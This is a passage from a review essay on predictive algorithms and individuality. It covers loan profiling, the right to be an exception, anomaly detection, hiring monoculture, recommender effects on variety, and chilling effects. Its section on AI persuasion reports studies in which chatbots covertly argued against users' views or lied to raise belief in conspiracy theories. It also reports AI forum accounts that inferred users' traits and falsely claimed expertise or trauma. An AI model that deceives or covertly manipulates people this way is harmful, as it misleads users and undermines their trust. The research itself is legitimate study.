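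Kohl limits her defence to generalisations with a sound basis in evidence, and she makes an exception for groups with a long history of disadvantage, which discrimination law protects. Criminal courts have also traditionally cared more about the innocent person they might convict than about efficiency. Her defence also depends on people knowing which signs others judge them by. A student can work for better grades, and a man who gets a tattoo has some idea how strangers will take it. De Laat's air passenger, who doesn't know that paying cash makes him look suspicious, has no such influence over how others see him. Schauer's argument therefore supports an employer who openly asks for good grades much more strongly than it supports a secret score.

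### What personalisation leaves out

Companies can answer the woman's complaint by profiling her in more detail. Instead of using only her age and sex, they can use 500 recorded attributes, a combination hardly anyone else shares. Kohl thinks "personalisation" is still something of a misnomer, because the company puts the customer in a very small category and treats everybody in it the same way.

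Rouvroy's deeper objection is that profiling works with fragments smaller than a person, such as a purchase or a journey, and patterns larger than a person, but never deals with the person herself. Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, the French original of their article, describe the procedure as breaking individual cases into data and rebuilding them from correlations. The rebuilt case need not resemble any average. It may fit only one woman in the country and still, in Rouvroy's view, ignore her singularity, because it leaves out her ability to explain her actions and to act differently.

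A person can be singular in two senses. She may combine traits that rarely go together, which a sufficiently detailed profile can record. She also has reasons of her own, which she can explain and revise. More data helps with rare combinations, but it doesn't give her a chance to explain her reasons.

An institution could ask people for their reasons, as the Dutch survey asked people whether they intended to have children, but each answer would enter the formula as one more measurement. When a woman tells a loan officer that she missed three payments because her employer went bankrupt, the officer can ask for proof, believe her and disregard the missed payments. Listening to her explanation differs from adding her answer to a formula, even if both methods are equally accurate. Rouvroy is right that the formula leaves something out, although Schauer would say that loan officers who listen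 to explanations also accept bad ones.

### Right on average, wrong about a few

The complaint that prediction misjudges unusual people is easier to test because it concerns errors. Engineers usually train a model to minimize its average error, then report its success as another average. The computer scientists Cen and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that good results on both averages do not guarantee that a rule works for a particular person.

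Suppose 1,000 people in a coastal town apply for loans, and the lender knows only whether their bank accounts ran empty last winter. Twenty of them work on fishing boats and earn nothing then, so their accounts run empty every winter, but they nearly always repay.

| Applicants | Number | Will default | Lender predicts | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, account never empty | 880 | 44 | Repayment | 44 |
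| Salaried, account ran empty | 100 | 80 | Default | 20 |
| Fishing crews, account ran empty | 20 | 2 | Default | 18 |

A lender that predicts default for everyone whose account ran empty makes 82 errors, the fewest possible using that fact alone. It is right about 92% of all applicants and 93% of salaried applicants, but only 10% of the fishing crews.

Replacing the yes-or-no prediction with a probability wouldn't help the crews. Of the 120 people whose accounts ran empty, 82 will default, so a well-made model gives each of them a 68% risk. That figure is correct for the group as a whole but far too high for the crews, whose true rate is 10%. The lender has treated like cases alike, as far as it can tell from its records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative ideas of fairness, such as this one, from non-comparative ones, and the crews need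 the non-comparative kind.

If the lender also records occupation, it can predict repayment for the crews, and its errors fall from 82 to 66. But Cen and Raghavan warn that exceptions often have causes other than a missing fact. The training records may contain too few people of a certain kind, or the formula may be too simple to describe them. The data may also be out of date, as it would be if a new quota halved the catch.

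Adding detail can make a prediction less certain, because it leaves fewer similar people to compare someone with. A lender that sorted its 20 fishing crews by age, port and type of boat might find only one earlier borrower who matched a new applicant, and the decision would then depend on whether that borrower happened to repay.

Small changes in the training data can change who the exceptions are, and Cen and Raghavan stress that the exceptions don't correspond neatly to demographic groups. Discrimination law protects people by race, sex and similar traits, so it may offer no protection to a person who is misjudged.

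### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a new legal right. Decision-makers could not presume that a data-driven rule suits the person they are judging. They would have to take care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception, and the more harm the decision could do, the more care they would have to take. When the harm is grave, they would have to start by presuming that the person is an exception. Cen and Raghavan cite a precedent from 1976, when the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the character and record of the individual offender.

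The right would require institutions to consider how much relevant information the rule takes into account (which Cen and Raghavan call individualisation), how much uncertainty is left, and how much harm the decision may cause. In their extreme example, officials decide whether to confine a newborn for life because of a forecast that the child will commit murder. Even if the forecast used every fact available at birth, far too much would still be unknown to justify the confinement.

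An institution would have to justify its rule on these grounds before using it. The person could then challenge the decision in three stages, which Cen and Raghavan adapt from American employment law. She would first argue that the institution had neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The institution could reply that doing better would have cost too much or harmed others disproportionately. She could still win by proposing a better procedure that avoided both problems.

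A defendant would not have to prove the forecast wrong to invoke the right to be an exception, so even someone in jail, who can't prove it wrong, could use the right. A court that sentenced people by coin toss would violate the right even when the sentence was correct. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin court reasoned that he could have checked his report's accuracy by denying or explaining the information in it. Cen and Raghavan reply that this placed an enormous burden on him, and that a tool's accuracy across many defendants doesn't show that it suited his case.

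The word "exception" fits yes-or-no rules better than it fits probabilities. The lender discussed earlier refused a woman because it put her risk of default at 8%. If she would have repaid, she is not an exception to the model's forecast, which implied that 92 out of 100 people like her would repay. She needs a limit on how much harm a lender may do to her on the strength of an 8% risk. Cen and Raghavan's demand that certainty should match harm could supply one, but they leave the measurement of harm to others and don't say how much certainty is enough. Courts would have to work that out over many cases, though some would be easy. If a city detained everyone on a list of likely offenders, and 96% of them would never have offended, it could not claim to have excluded the possibility of exceptions.

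### When distance raises the alarm

A model trained on records of earlier thieves tends to miss anyone who steals in a new way. Anomaly detection can catch these thieves without needing earlier examples, because it picks out the people whose records differ most from everybody else's.

An invented security agency could do this with phone records. Its analysts first choose what to measure, say the number of nights a person spends away from home each month and the number of different people she calls each week. They then work out what is usual. The average person spends 2 nights away, with a typical spread (the standard deviation) of 2, and calls 20 people, with a spread of 5. The next step is to calculate how far each person lies from the average:

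distance = √[((nights − 2) ÷ 2)² + ((people called − 20) ÷ 5)²]

A woman who spends 12 nights away and calls 32 people is 5 spreads from the average on one measure and 2.4 on the other, which gives a distance of about 5.5. The analysts have set a threshold of 4, so the software sends an alert. The distance would be the same whether she was smuggling weapons or touring with an orchestra. Real systems use many more measures and subtler ways of calculating distance, but they follow similar steps.

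An alert of this kind is weak evidence of guilt. If the agency flags the most unusual 0.1% of 10 million people, it will get 10,000 alerts even if none of those people is a terrorist. Adding measures makes it easier to stand out. With 20 unrelated measures, about 64% of people will be among the most unusual 5% on at least one. A careful smuggler can also make an alert less likely by leaving his phone at home and keeping regular hours, which is easier than giving up touring, as the cellist would have to do.

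In *Algorithmic Reason* (2022), Claudia Aradau, a scholar of international politics, and Tobias Blanke, who works on AI and the humanities, distinguish the anomaly from two older kinds of suspect, the enemy and the abnormal person. An enemy belongs to a hostile side, and an abnormal person breaks a norm of behaviour. An anomaly is only an irregularity in data, such as a point far from other points, a sudden spike in activity or an odd position in a network. A person can be flagged as an anomaly without anyone thinking that she is hostile or lives badly. Aradau and Blanke regard this change as distinctive but do not call it a complete break with the past.

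An agency that wants to identify unusual people also needs records of everyone else. Aradau and Blanke describe a case that campaign groups brought against Britain's intelligence agencies at the European Court of Human Rights. The groups argued that a message between two Londoners might travel through servers in California, which made Britain's bulk surveillance likely to intercept it. The agencies could then subject it to automated profiling. Border agencies are interested in similar methods. In 2020 the European Commission considered using AI to group visa applicants by similarities that software had detected automatically, including patterns that no official had previously thought strange.

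A touring cellist flagged as unusual is worse placed to defend herself than someone accused of an offence, because she has no accusation to answer. She can't deny being unusual, and she may not know in what respect. But an alert need not do her much harm. If her bank blocks her card after a purchase in a distant country at three in the morning, it phones her, and she explains that she is on tour. The bank has compared the purchase with her own habits and given her a chance to explain. The complaint that prediction treats difference as a threat is strongest where alerts lead to repeated searches or a refused visa and no one will listen to the explanation. People then suffer for living unusually, even if no official disapproves of how they live.

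### Absorbed or missing

If Rouvroy is right about backward performativity, someone who defies a pattern can't show that the pattern is wrong, because their case just becomes more training data. Rouvroy uses a distinction from the sociologist Luc Boltanski to explain what is lost. He calls the orderly picture that institutions construct "reality", and whatever happens "the world". When something happens that doesn't fit the picture, people can ask whether the institution's categories were wrong. A court that meets an unforeseen case has to argue about its rule in public, whereas a music service just adds another correlation when a customer loves both death metal and Gregorian chant.

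The argument is more convincing for companies that see what their customers do next, such as shops and streaming services, than for lenders. If the lender in the coastal town refuses all the fishing crews, none of them can repay, so the lender never gets the data that would correct its mistake. The crews would be better off if the system did absorb them. Cen and Raghavan describe the same problem in welfare. An algorithm wrongly marks a few claimants as likely fraudsters, many agencies turn them down, and engineers train the next version on the people the agencies accepted.

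Absorption can also help people who do not fit the pattern. If a few crews got loans and repaid them, a retrained model would start to approve the others. Rouvroy could reply that the lender would have changed its rule without anyone having to admit that the old one was unjust. That is a loss, but a fisherman who needs a loan for a new engine would probably accept it.

### One model, many employers

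Someone misjudged by one institution can usually try another, but this helps less if the institutions all use the same model. Suppose five employers each reject 30% of applicants. If they decide independently, all five will reject 0.24% of applicants (0.3⁵), or about 24 out of 10,000. If they share a model, all five will reject the same 30%, or 3,000 out of 10,000.

When many firms use the same algorithm, computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) recall how Kyle Behm, an American, failed to get one job after another. He eventually learned that the firms were all using the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

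The largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database, so the score measured how closely an applicant's play resembled that of existing staff. The software advised against 42% of applications on average, which the study counts as rejections because employers had too many applicants to review by hand.

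Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected by the models for all four. If each model had independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, compared with roughly 1 in 6,000 if the rejections had been independent. This was partly because pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. Some employers also shared a model, although few people applied to two firms that used the same one.

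The 4% is about 21 people, since only 522 applicants in the data applied for exactly ten positions. Most applicants (84%) applied for just one. The finding for four positions is more reliable because it covers more than 35,000 people.

Bommasani and colleagues show that the same people failed repeatedly, but not how many of them would have done better with different vendors. They compare their data with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and rejections followed the pattern expected of independent decisions. But the economists had designed those applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak one will often fail at several firms that use different software. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of how good the applicants were.

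They also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and got results for 939 people. All of them passed at least 52 models, so even the least favoured applicant would have fitted some employer's pattern. But finding that employer could take many attempts. When the researchers simulated people applying more widely within their own part of the job market, it took 25 applications to bring the share who failed everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

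### Are more people left out, or different people?

The philosopher Hedden and the computer scientist Raghavan, who helped propose the right to be an exception, think that the usual objection to monoculture fails. If five employers have 100 jobs each and 700 people apply, 200 will be left without a job whatever software the employers use. When all five rank applicants identically, the first hires the top 100, the second hires the next 100, and so on down the ranking, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. The calculation with 0.24% and 30% is based on employers hiring everyone above a fixed score, which would require more jobs when the models differ.

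Employers may also have reasons not to follow a shared ranking. A firm that knows its rivals are pursuing the same few people has good reason to look further down the list. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) starts from the case where every firm interviews the same top scorers, and studies whether strategic firms would spread their interviews more widely.

Hedden and Raghavan's reply is convincing about jobs, but it doesn't carry over easily to loans. A lender has no fixed number of places to fill, and can accept anyone whose predicted risk is low enough. If all five lenders in the region use the model that misjudges fishing crews, the crews get no loans, and nobody else gets one in their place. Bail, insurance and locked shop doors are similar. The gap between 0.24% and 30% still exaggerates the injustice, because some of the people who would get a loan from one of five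 independent lenders are bad risks whom that lender overrated.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared model would leave the same people jobless year after year, since any decent model responds to new qualifications and recent work. They give more weight to an objection about learning. Suppose the first few recruiters on a hiring website scroll past a woman's profile. The site counts this as evidence that she is a weak candidate and stops showing her to other recruiters, so nobody finds out whether she is any good.

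Hedden and Raghavan tested the idea with a simulation in which 1,000 people in turn chose between two options of unknown quality. Each person picked whichever had done better so far. If the better option had an unlucky start, people who shared all their records could abandon it for good. When the people were divided into groups that kept separate records, the population as a whole identified the better option more often. An applicant with an unusual history resembles the option with the unlucky start, because institutions have little evidence about her and may stop collecting it early.

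### When a finer model helps

Crude rules also fail unusual people, and often fail more of them than predictive models do. A bank manager who refuses anyone with an empty account will reject every fishing crew that has one, whereas a model that includes occupation can accept them. Software can also search for exceptions. Hedden and Raghavan cite Li and colleagues (2026), who used a large American company's hiring data to test an algorithm that favours candidates whose quality is harder to predict. It selected a more diverse group than algorithms that ranked candidates by estimated quality, because the estimates for minority candidates were more uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that firms will adopt such methods widely, since each firm would have to pay for experiments that mostly benefit later users.

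New kinds of data do not guarantee a better result. The pymetrics games recorded nothing as obvious as a name or a school, and the company tried to remove bias from its models. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a gap too small to prompt an investigation under American guidelines. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, they found a gap large enough to prompt one in about 11% of positions. The overall average had hidden these gaps, just as the lender's overall average hid its errors about fishing crews.

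A more detailed model helps an unusual person if the institution records what makes her different and has seen how enough people like her turned out. The fishing crews meet both conditions once a lender has recorded their occupation and lent to some of them. The institution must also have a reason to accept her, since it could use the same detail to find new grounds for refusal. A more detailed model doesn't help the cellist, who may stand out more as the agency adds measures. Nor does it help a borrower whose circumstances are unique, because even a lender that knew every detail would have nobody to compare her with and would have to ask her.

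## Do predictive systems make people's choices more alike?

Lenders find it hard to predict what a borrower will do if nobody shares her circumstances. Leslie fears that people like her will disappear, because institutions that rely on prediction will push everyone back towards the patterns already on record. His fear combines two possible changes, since people could become more like their past selves or more like one another. If a streaming service learns that one man loves westerns and his neighbour loves ballet, and then shows each man only what he loves, both become more predictable but have less in common.

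### Variety within a person and between people

Researchers therefore measure the two kinds of variety separately. For variety within one person, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, used Shannon entropy, which rises as someone spreads her choices more evenly over more categories. If s is the share of a woman's podcast listening that goes to a category, and Σ means adding up over all the categories, then:

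entropy = −Σ s × ln(s)

The entropy of her listening is 0 if she listens only to comedy, 0.69 if she splits her time equally between comedy and news, and 1.39 if she splits it equally among four categories.

A simple measure of how alike two people are is the Jaccard index:

overlap = titles that both have chosen ÷ titles that at least one of them has chosen

The overlap between two people's choices is 0 if they have no titles in common and 1 if they have chosen exactly the same titles. Many studies of streaming and shopping instead report market concentration, the sum of the squared market shares of all the titles. It is high when a few hits take most of the audience.

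Suppose that four people can watch four programmes, A to D, and that each person divides her time equally among the programmes she watches.

| What they watch | Entropy of each person | Overlap between any two | Market concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programme each, all different | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Everyone watches A and B | 0.69 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Everyone watches all four | 1.39 | 1 | 0.25 |

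Holtz and colleagues use the change from the first row to the second to show how a recommender could broaden each person's tastes while making everyone's tastes the same. A change from the third row to the first would reduce the variety each person watches and leave them sharing nothing with the others. Market concentration would stay the same even though overlap falls from 1 to 0, so sales figures alone can't show whether people are becoming more alike.

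### What the simulations suggested

Platforms seldom let outsiders experiment on their users, so much of the early research relied on models and simulations. According to Holtz and colleagues, many of these studies argued that recommenders make each person's choices more varied but concentrate everyone's choices on the same items. Recommenders learn from past choices, so they have far more data on popular items.

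Newer simulations are more realistic. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They simulated two years of choices, retraining eight kinds of recommender every month and varying how often people followed the recommendations. On Amazon, three recommenders more than doubled the average overlap between customers when people followed every recommendation instead of none. On Last.fm, where the catalogue was much larger, the biggest increase was about 15%. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found an increase of 110% for one recommender.

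Barlacchi and colleagues put most weight on their finding that each simulated person's choices became less varied as the months passed, whichever recommender they used. But this happened at every level of reliance on recommendations tested, including zero, so recommendations can't explain the decline. The cause may be how the simulated people choose for themselves, since 40% of the options they consider come from their own history and another 40% from the current bestsellers.

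### What happened when platforms changed their recommendations

In field experiments, researchers can observe how people choose instead of guessing. Holtz and colleagues studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app showed each of them a shelf of ten podcasts. For some, a model picked the podcasts based on the user's music history. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own sex, age group and country.

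The personalised shelf increased podcast listening by 29%. Among people who played at least one podcast, each person's listening was less varied in the personalised group, with entropy 11.5% lower on average, while variety between people was 6% higher. Holtz and colleagues warn that the 11.5% difference isn't a causal effect. Personalisation led many more people to try a podcast, and they may have narrower habits than the people who would have listened anyway. The result still fits the example of the westerns and the ballet better than it fits a population with identical tastes.

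Both groups received predictions, since the popular podcasts were a guess based on a crude profile. The experiment therefore suggests that finer predictions make people less alike than cruder ones do, but it does not show how either compares with no prediction. Holtz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar that found a different pattern. Introducing a recommender left the variety of each person's choices unchanged or slightly higher, but reduced variety overall. Holtz and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to the measures, algorithms and settings.

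The largest recent test comes from Netflix, where recommendations account for about 80% of viewing. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million subscribers in early 2025. The company froze the recommender for one group and gave the other every improvement its engineers made during the period. With the improved version, market concentration fell by 1.2%. Subscribers played 1.2% more distinct titles, although total plays rose by only 0.6%. The audience moved from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, while the least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing.

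Aridor and colleagues explain that a recommender with little information about a title falls back on recommending popular ones, and that a better recommender needs less information before it can suggest less popular titles. All of them worked for Netflix during the research, and they compare a new recommender with a slightly older one. They also measure how concentrated viewing is across titles, not how much subscribers' choices overlap, so subscribers could in principle have broadened their viewing in the same direction.

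*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates what Netflix viewers would do under more drastic changes to its recommendations, using a model of their choices that a randomised experiment helped to validate. Recommending the most popular titles would reduce viewing by 12% and make it much less varied, while recommending titles at random would reduce viewing by 16% and hardly make it more varied. Faced with a random selection, people apparently watch less or look for what they already know.

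*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a related experiment in India. For a month, a social network similar to TikTok gave 2 million users randomly chosen posts, while another 6 million kept their personalised feeds. Users with the random feed spent 35% less time on the platform. They saw 27% fewer posts attacking minorities but were 18% more likely to share such a post when they saw one. Those who had previously seen the most of these posts cut their use the most and reported spending more time on other platforms. The two groups' political attitudes were indistinguishable, and the survey was precise enough to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points.

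Kalra concludes that users' tastes were largely fixed and that they went looking for what the random feed left out. This counts against the idea that people need constant steering to stay as they are, because tastes that depended on the personalised feed should have changed during a month without it. But a month is a short time to undo tastes that a feed may have taken years to form, and the experiment can't show how people came to have them.

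An accidental discovery on another short-video platform is better evidence for steering. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign in which celebrities told users to go to bed. The platform promoted the clips between 1 and 5 a.m. to a randomly chosen group, whose late-night use rose by 14.75%. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities, and had shown them so few celebrity videos that they had no chance to reveal the taste. The bedtime clips let them reveal it, and the recommender began to show them more celebrity videos.

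Until then, these users had been trapped by the system's mistake, like the fishing crews whom no lender would accept. They had been watching what the platform predicted partly because it showed them little else. But they still had the taste it had overlooked, and a few clips were enough to bring it out. The platform had steered what they watched, but it seems to have left their tastes more or less intact.

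Feeds can narrow quickly. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers set up TikTok accounts, searched for a topic and watched 25 videos about it. They then recorded the next 200 videos the app offered, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. For cooking and for sports betting, 89 of the 200 were on the topic. More than half the videos were about something else, even though the accounts, unlike most people, were designed to have a single interest.

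### Predicting words and predicting people

Chatbots might make people more alike in a different way, by giving them words, ideas and advice from the same few systems. The language models behind chatbots produce text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Data scientists call this prediction, but it is not a forecast about the user. A model can complete a woman's covering letter by estimating how such letters usually continue, without estimating whether she will get the job, repay a loan or commit a crime.

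Both kinds of prediction rely on patterns in past records, and both can change the behaviour that later records will contain. Suppose four friends each want a name for a café. If they all ask the same model, each may get more ideas than she would have had alone, but the four lists may well contain the same names. This would be the change from the first row of the table to the second, with more variety for each person and less variety between people.

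*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) treats such sameness as a safety problem, because rare knowledge and rare cases often matter out of proportion to their number. New products, for example, often come from unusual users, and a driverless car's safety depends on how it handles unusual situations. This is an argument about what people would lose, and measuring the loss requires comparing work by people who use the same model with work by people who don't, looking at both how much the pieces overlap and how good each one is.

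*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) suggests one way people's opinions could converge. In voice conversations, a language model shifted people's opinions even without instructions to persuade them, and those who initially disagreed with it moved more. If one model talked to everybody, the people furthest from its view would tend to move towards it, and the range of opinion would shrink. However, the experiment measured the effect of a conversation, and people also hear from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots.

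People might also act more alike without thinking more alike. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and let some of them discuss inflation and their own finances with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. The conversations changed people's planned and actual spending but hardly affected their uncertainty or their understanding of inflation. Gorodnichenko and Heil didn't measure whether households became more alike, but an assistant that generally advises millions of households to spend less could make their spending more similar than their circumstances are.

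The difference between the two kinds of prediction disappears when researchers use a language model to stand in for people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) examines survey respondents that a model simulates from a short list of characteristics. The most common answer to a question about interest in politics made up 89% of the simulated responses. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were similarly poor at predicting who would disagree with the majority. A company or political party that consulted simulated people instead of real ones might therefore design its products or policies for a public more uniform than the real one.

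### Steering people without their noticing

In Rouvroy's theory, predictive systems could also make people more alike in a more sinister way, by acting on them before they have had time to think. Secret persuasion by a chatbot would come close to this, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's own view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

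Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

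The covert chatbot's small effect is reassuring about one kind of unnoticed control, but it may mean that people seldom met the arguments, not that they resisted them. The chatbot could introduce its arguments only when a relevant topic came up, which would rarely happen for someone who used it for recipes and spreadsheets. A video feed doesn't have this limit, because it determines which topics come up. Kalra's experiment is somewhat reassuring about feeds, since replacing the whole feed for a month did not change political attitudes.

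AI is very effective at open persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the AI systems moved people's views about 5 points further than the elite debaters and professional canvassers did.

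Hiding an AI's intent to persuade may not make it more persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy theories, researchers told some people that the AI would try to persuade them. These people still lowered their belief by 9 points, and the warning had no detectable effect. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which concerned British policy issues, found that disclosure does reduce persuasion. One of its warnings showed people the chatbot's instructions, which is much more specific than a general notice.

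Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An open conversation can involve either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that could lie. The model was able to raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy, so they can know they are talking to a machine without recognizing how it is influencing them. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people.

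These systems don't seem to need a detailed profile of each person to persuade people. Argyle (2025) found that messages tailored to the individual were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. This fits poorly with the theory of a prediction society, in which power comes from knowing what each person is likely to do. A system that gives everyone much the same message could still make people more alike, but it would do so as a newspaper or a preacher does, without predicting each person's behaviour.

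The covert chatbot also pushed against people's existing views, whereas a system that acts on predictions usually goes along with them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested both approaches, using chatbots that tried either to weaken or to strengthen what people already believed. The chatbots made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that a conversation supporting those views could make anyone more confident.

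The eight-week experiment did not test several kinds of hidden influence. It dealt with a policy on which people already had a view, and a slight push might have more effect on a purchase or a question they had never considered. Its chatbot also didn't pretend to be human. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an earlier experiment in which 34 AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments on an online forum over four months. The accounts inferred users' sex, age, ethnicity and politics from old posts, and some claimed professional expertise or personal trauma that they could not have had. The analysis describes these tactics but doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. Tadepalli looked for signs of powerful AI persuasion outside experiments and found none, but such a search is most likely to miss influence that works only if people don't notice it.

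### Does a society need people who live differently?

The main argument that sameness matters, even if everyone were content with it, is that unusual ways of living are a reserve that society may need later. Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *From Social Data Mining to Forecasting Socio-Economic Crises*, argue that new ideas start with a few supporters and nobody can tell in advance which will be needed, so a society must keep "a pool of minorities" to adapt when conditions change. *FuturICT* (2012) adds that privacy protects these minorities from pressure to conform.

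Suppose a region has 100 farms, of which 95 grow wheat and 5 grow a hardier grain that earns 20% less. In an ordinary year, the region earns 1% less than it would if every farm grew wheat. When a wheat disease arrives, the five farms have the seed, tools and experience that the other 95 need. An adviser who recommended the most profitable crop to each farmer separately would have been right every year until then, but would have left no farm growing the hardier grain when the disease arrived.

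Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, fears that steering people with data could end in a "diversity collapse", which he compares to the loss of species in an ecosystem. The comparison is helpful, but an extinct species doesn't come back, whereas people can revive an old practice from books, borrow one from abroad or invent a new one. Some skills are lost when the last people who practise them die, so preserving a variety of practices has value, but probably less than the comparison implies.

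Helbing and Balietti also cite an experiment in which people guessed the answers to factual questions, such as the number of murders in a given year, and earned money for coming close. Independent guesses varied widely, but their range included the correct answer. When people could see one another's guesses, they converged, often on a range that excluded the correct answer. Helbing and Balietti thought recommender systems had the same effect, because they reinforced dominant opinions. That fear was reasonable in 2010, but the Spotify and Netflix results suggest it now applies better to bestseller lists than to personalised recommendations.

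Those results are about entertainment, and people can listen to different podcasts while farming, voting and raising children in the same way. Variety is also little use as a reserve if people never come across it. Helbing worries that personalised information will leave people unaware of how others think, so the wheat farmers might not know that the hardier grain existed. Holtz and colleagues found that each person's choices became narrower while differences between people grew, which on this argument is only partly good news.

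A society can also have too much difference. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), which defends diversity as a way for societies to detect their own errors, concedes that a society mostly of explorers could not build the stable institutions that long-term planning depends on. *Individualization as driving force of clustering phenomena in humans* (2010) similarly finds that pluralism needs a rough balance between the forces that draw people together and those that drive them apart. Helbing and Balietti go further than their evidence when they write that totalitarian regimes, for want of variety, are "sooner or later destined to fail", since they give no date and so no surviving regime could disprove the claim.

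The argument also has a moral weakness. It bases the value of minorities on what they may one day do for the majority, so it gives no reason to value people whose way of life will never be useful to anyone else. It also leaves open who should bear the loss. In the example, the region gives up 1% of its income, and the five farmers who chose to be different bear all of that loss.

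## What does prediction do to dissent?

The five farmers who grew an unusual grain gave up a fifth of their income, but people who dissent, openly opposing a government or a prevailing opinion, can lose a job, a visa or their freedom. A government that relied on prediction might stop them before they acted, or it might only frighten them into silence. Rouvroy and de Laat disagree about whether prediction frightens people at all, and evidence can help settle this.

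### Can people conform to a norm they never see?

Rouvroy thinks people can adjust to a camera outside a mosque or a union office, but not to a profile they never see. She therefore expects hidden profiling to reduce "anticipative conformity", her term for people adjusting their behaviour in advance.

De Laat expects people to guess at the hidden signs that predictions rely on. A man who wants a loan stays out of casinos, and a woman redoing her garden avoids ordering a lot of fertiliser online in case someone thinks she is making a bomb. People who have to guess may give up far more than any rule would require. Germany's constitutional court reasoned similarly, according to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025). It held that a person who is unsure whether anyone records deviant behaviour "will try not to attract attention by such behaviour".

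Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people refrain from lawful acts because they fear that someone will watch, record or flag them. Rouvroy and de Laat would expect this effect in different situations.

| What people know | Rouvroy expects | De Laat expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the profiling | No change | No change |
| That someone profiles them, but not which signs count | Little change | Widespread caution about lawful acts |
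| That someone watches them, and what the watcher objects to | Conformity | Conformity |

They disagree only about the middle row, so the most useful studies are of people who have just learned that someone is collecting data about them.

### Wikipedia after the Snowden revelations

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the NSA was collecting people's internet data through a programme called PRISM. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, examined whether the news changed what people read. He chose 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, more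 than 81 million in all.

Average monthly views were about a fifth lower after the revelations. Penney fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after June 2013, to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline. The sudden drop was over 30% of the previous month's views. It was just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had twice drawn huge numbers of readers during fighting in Gaza. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

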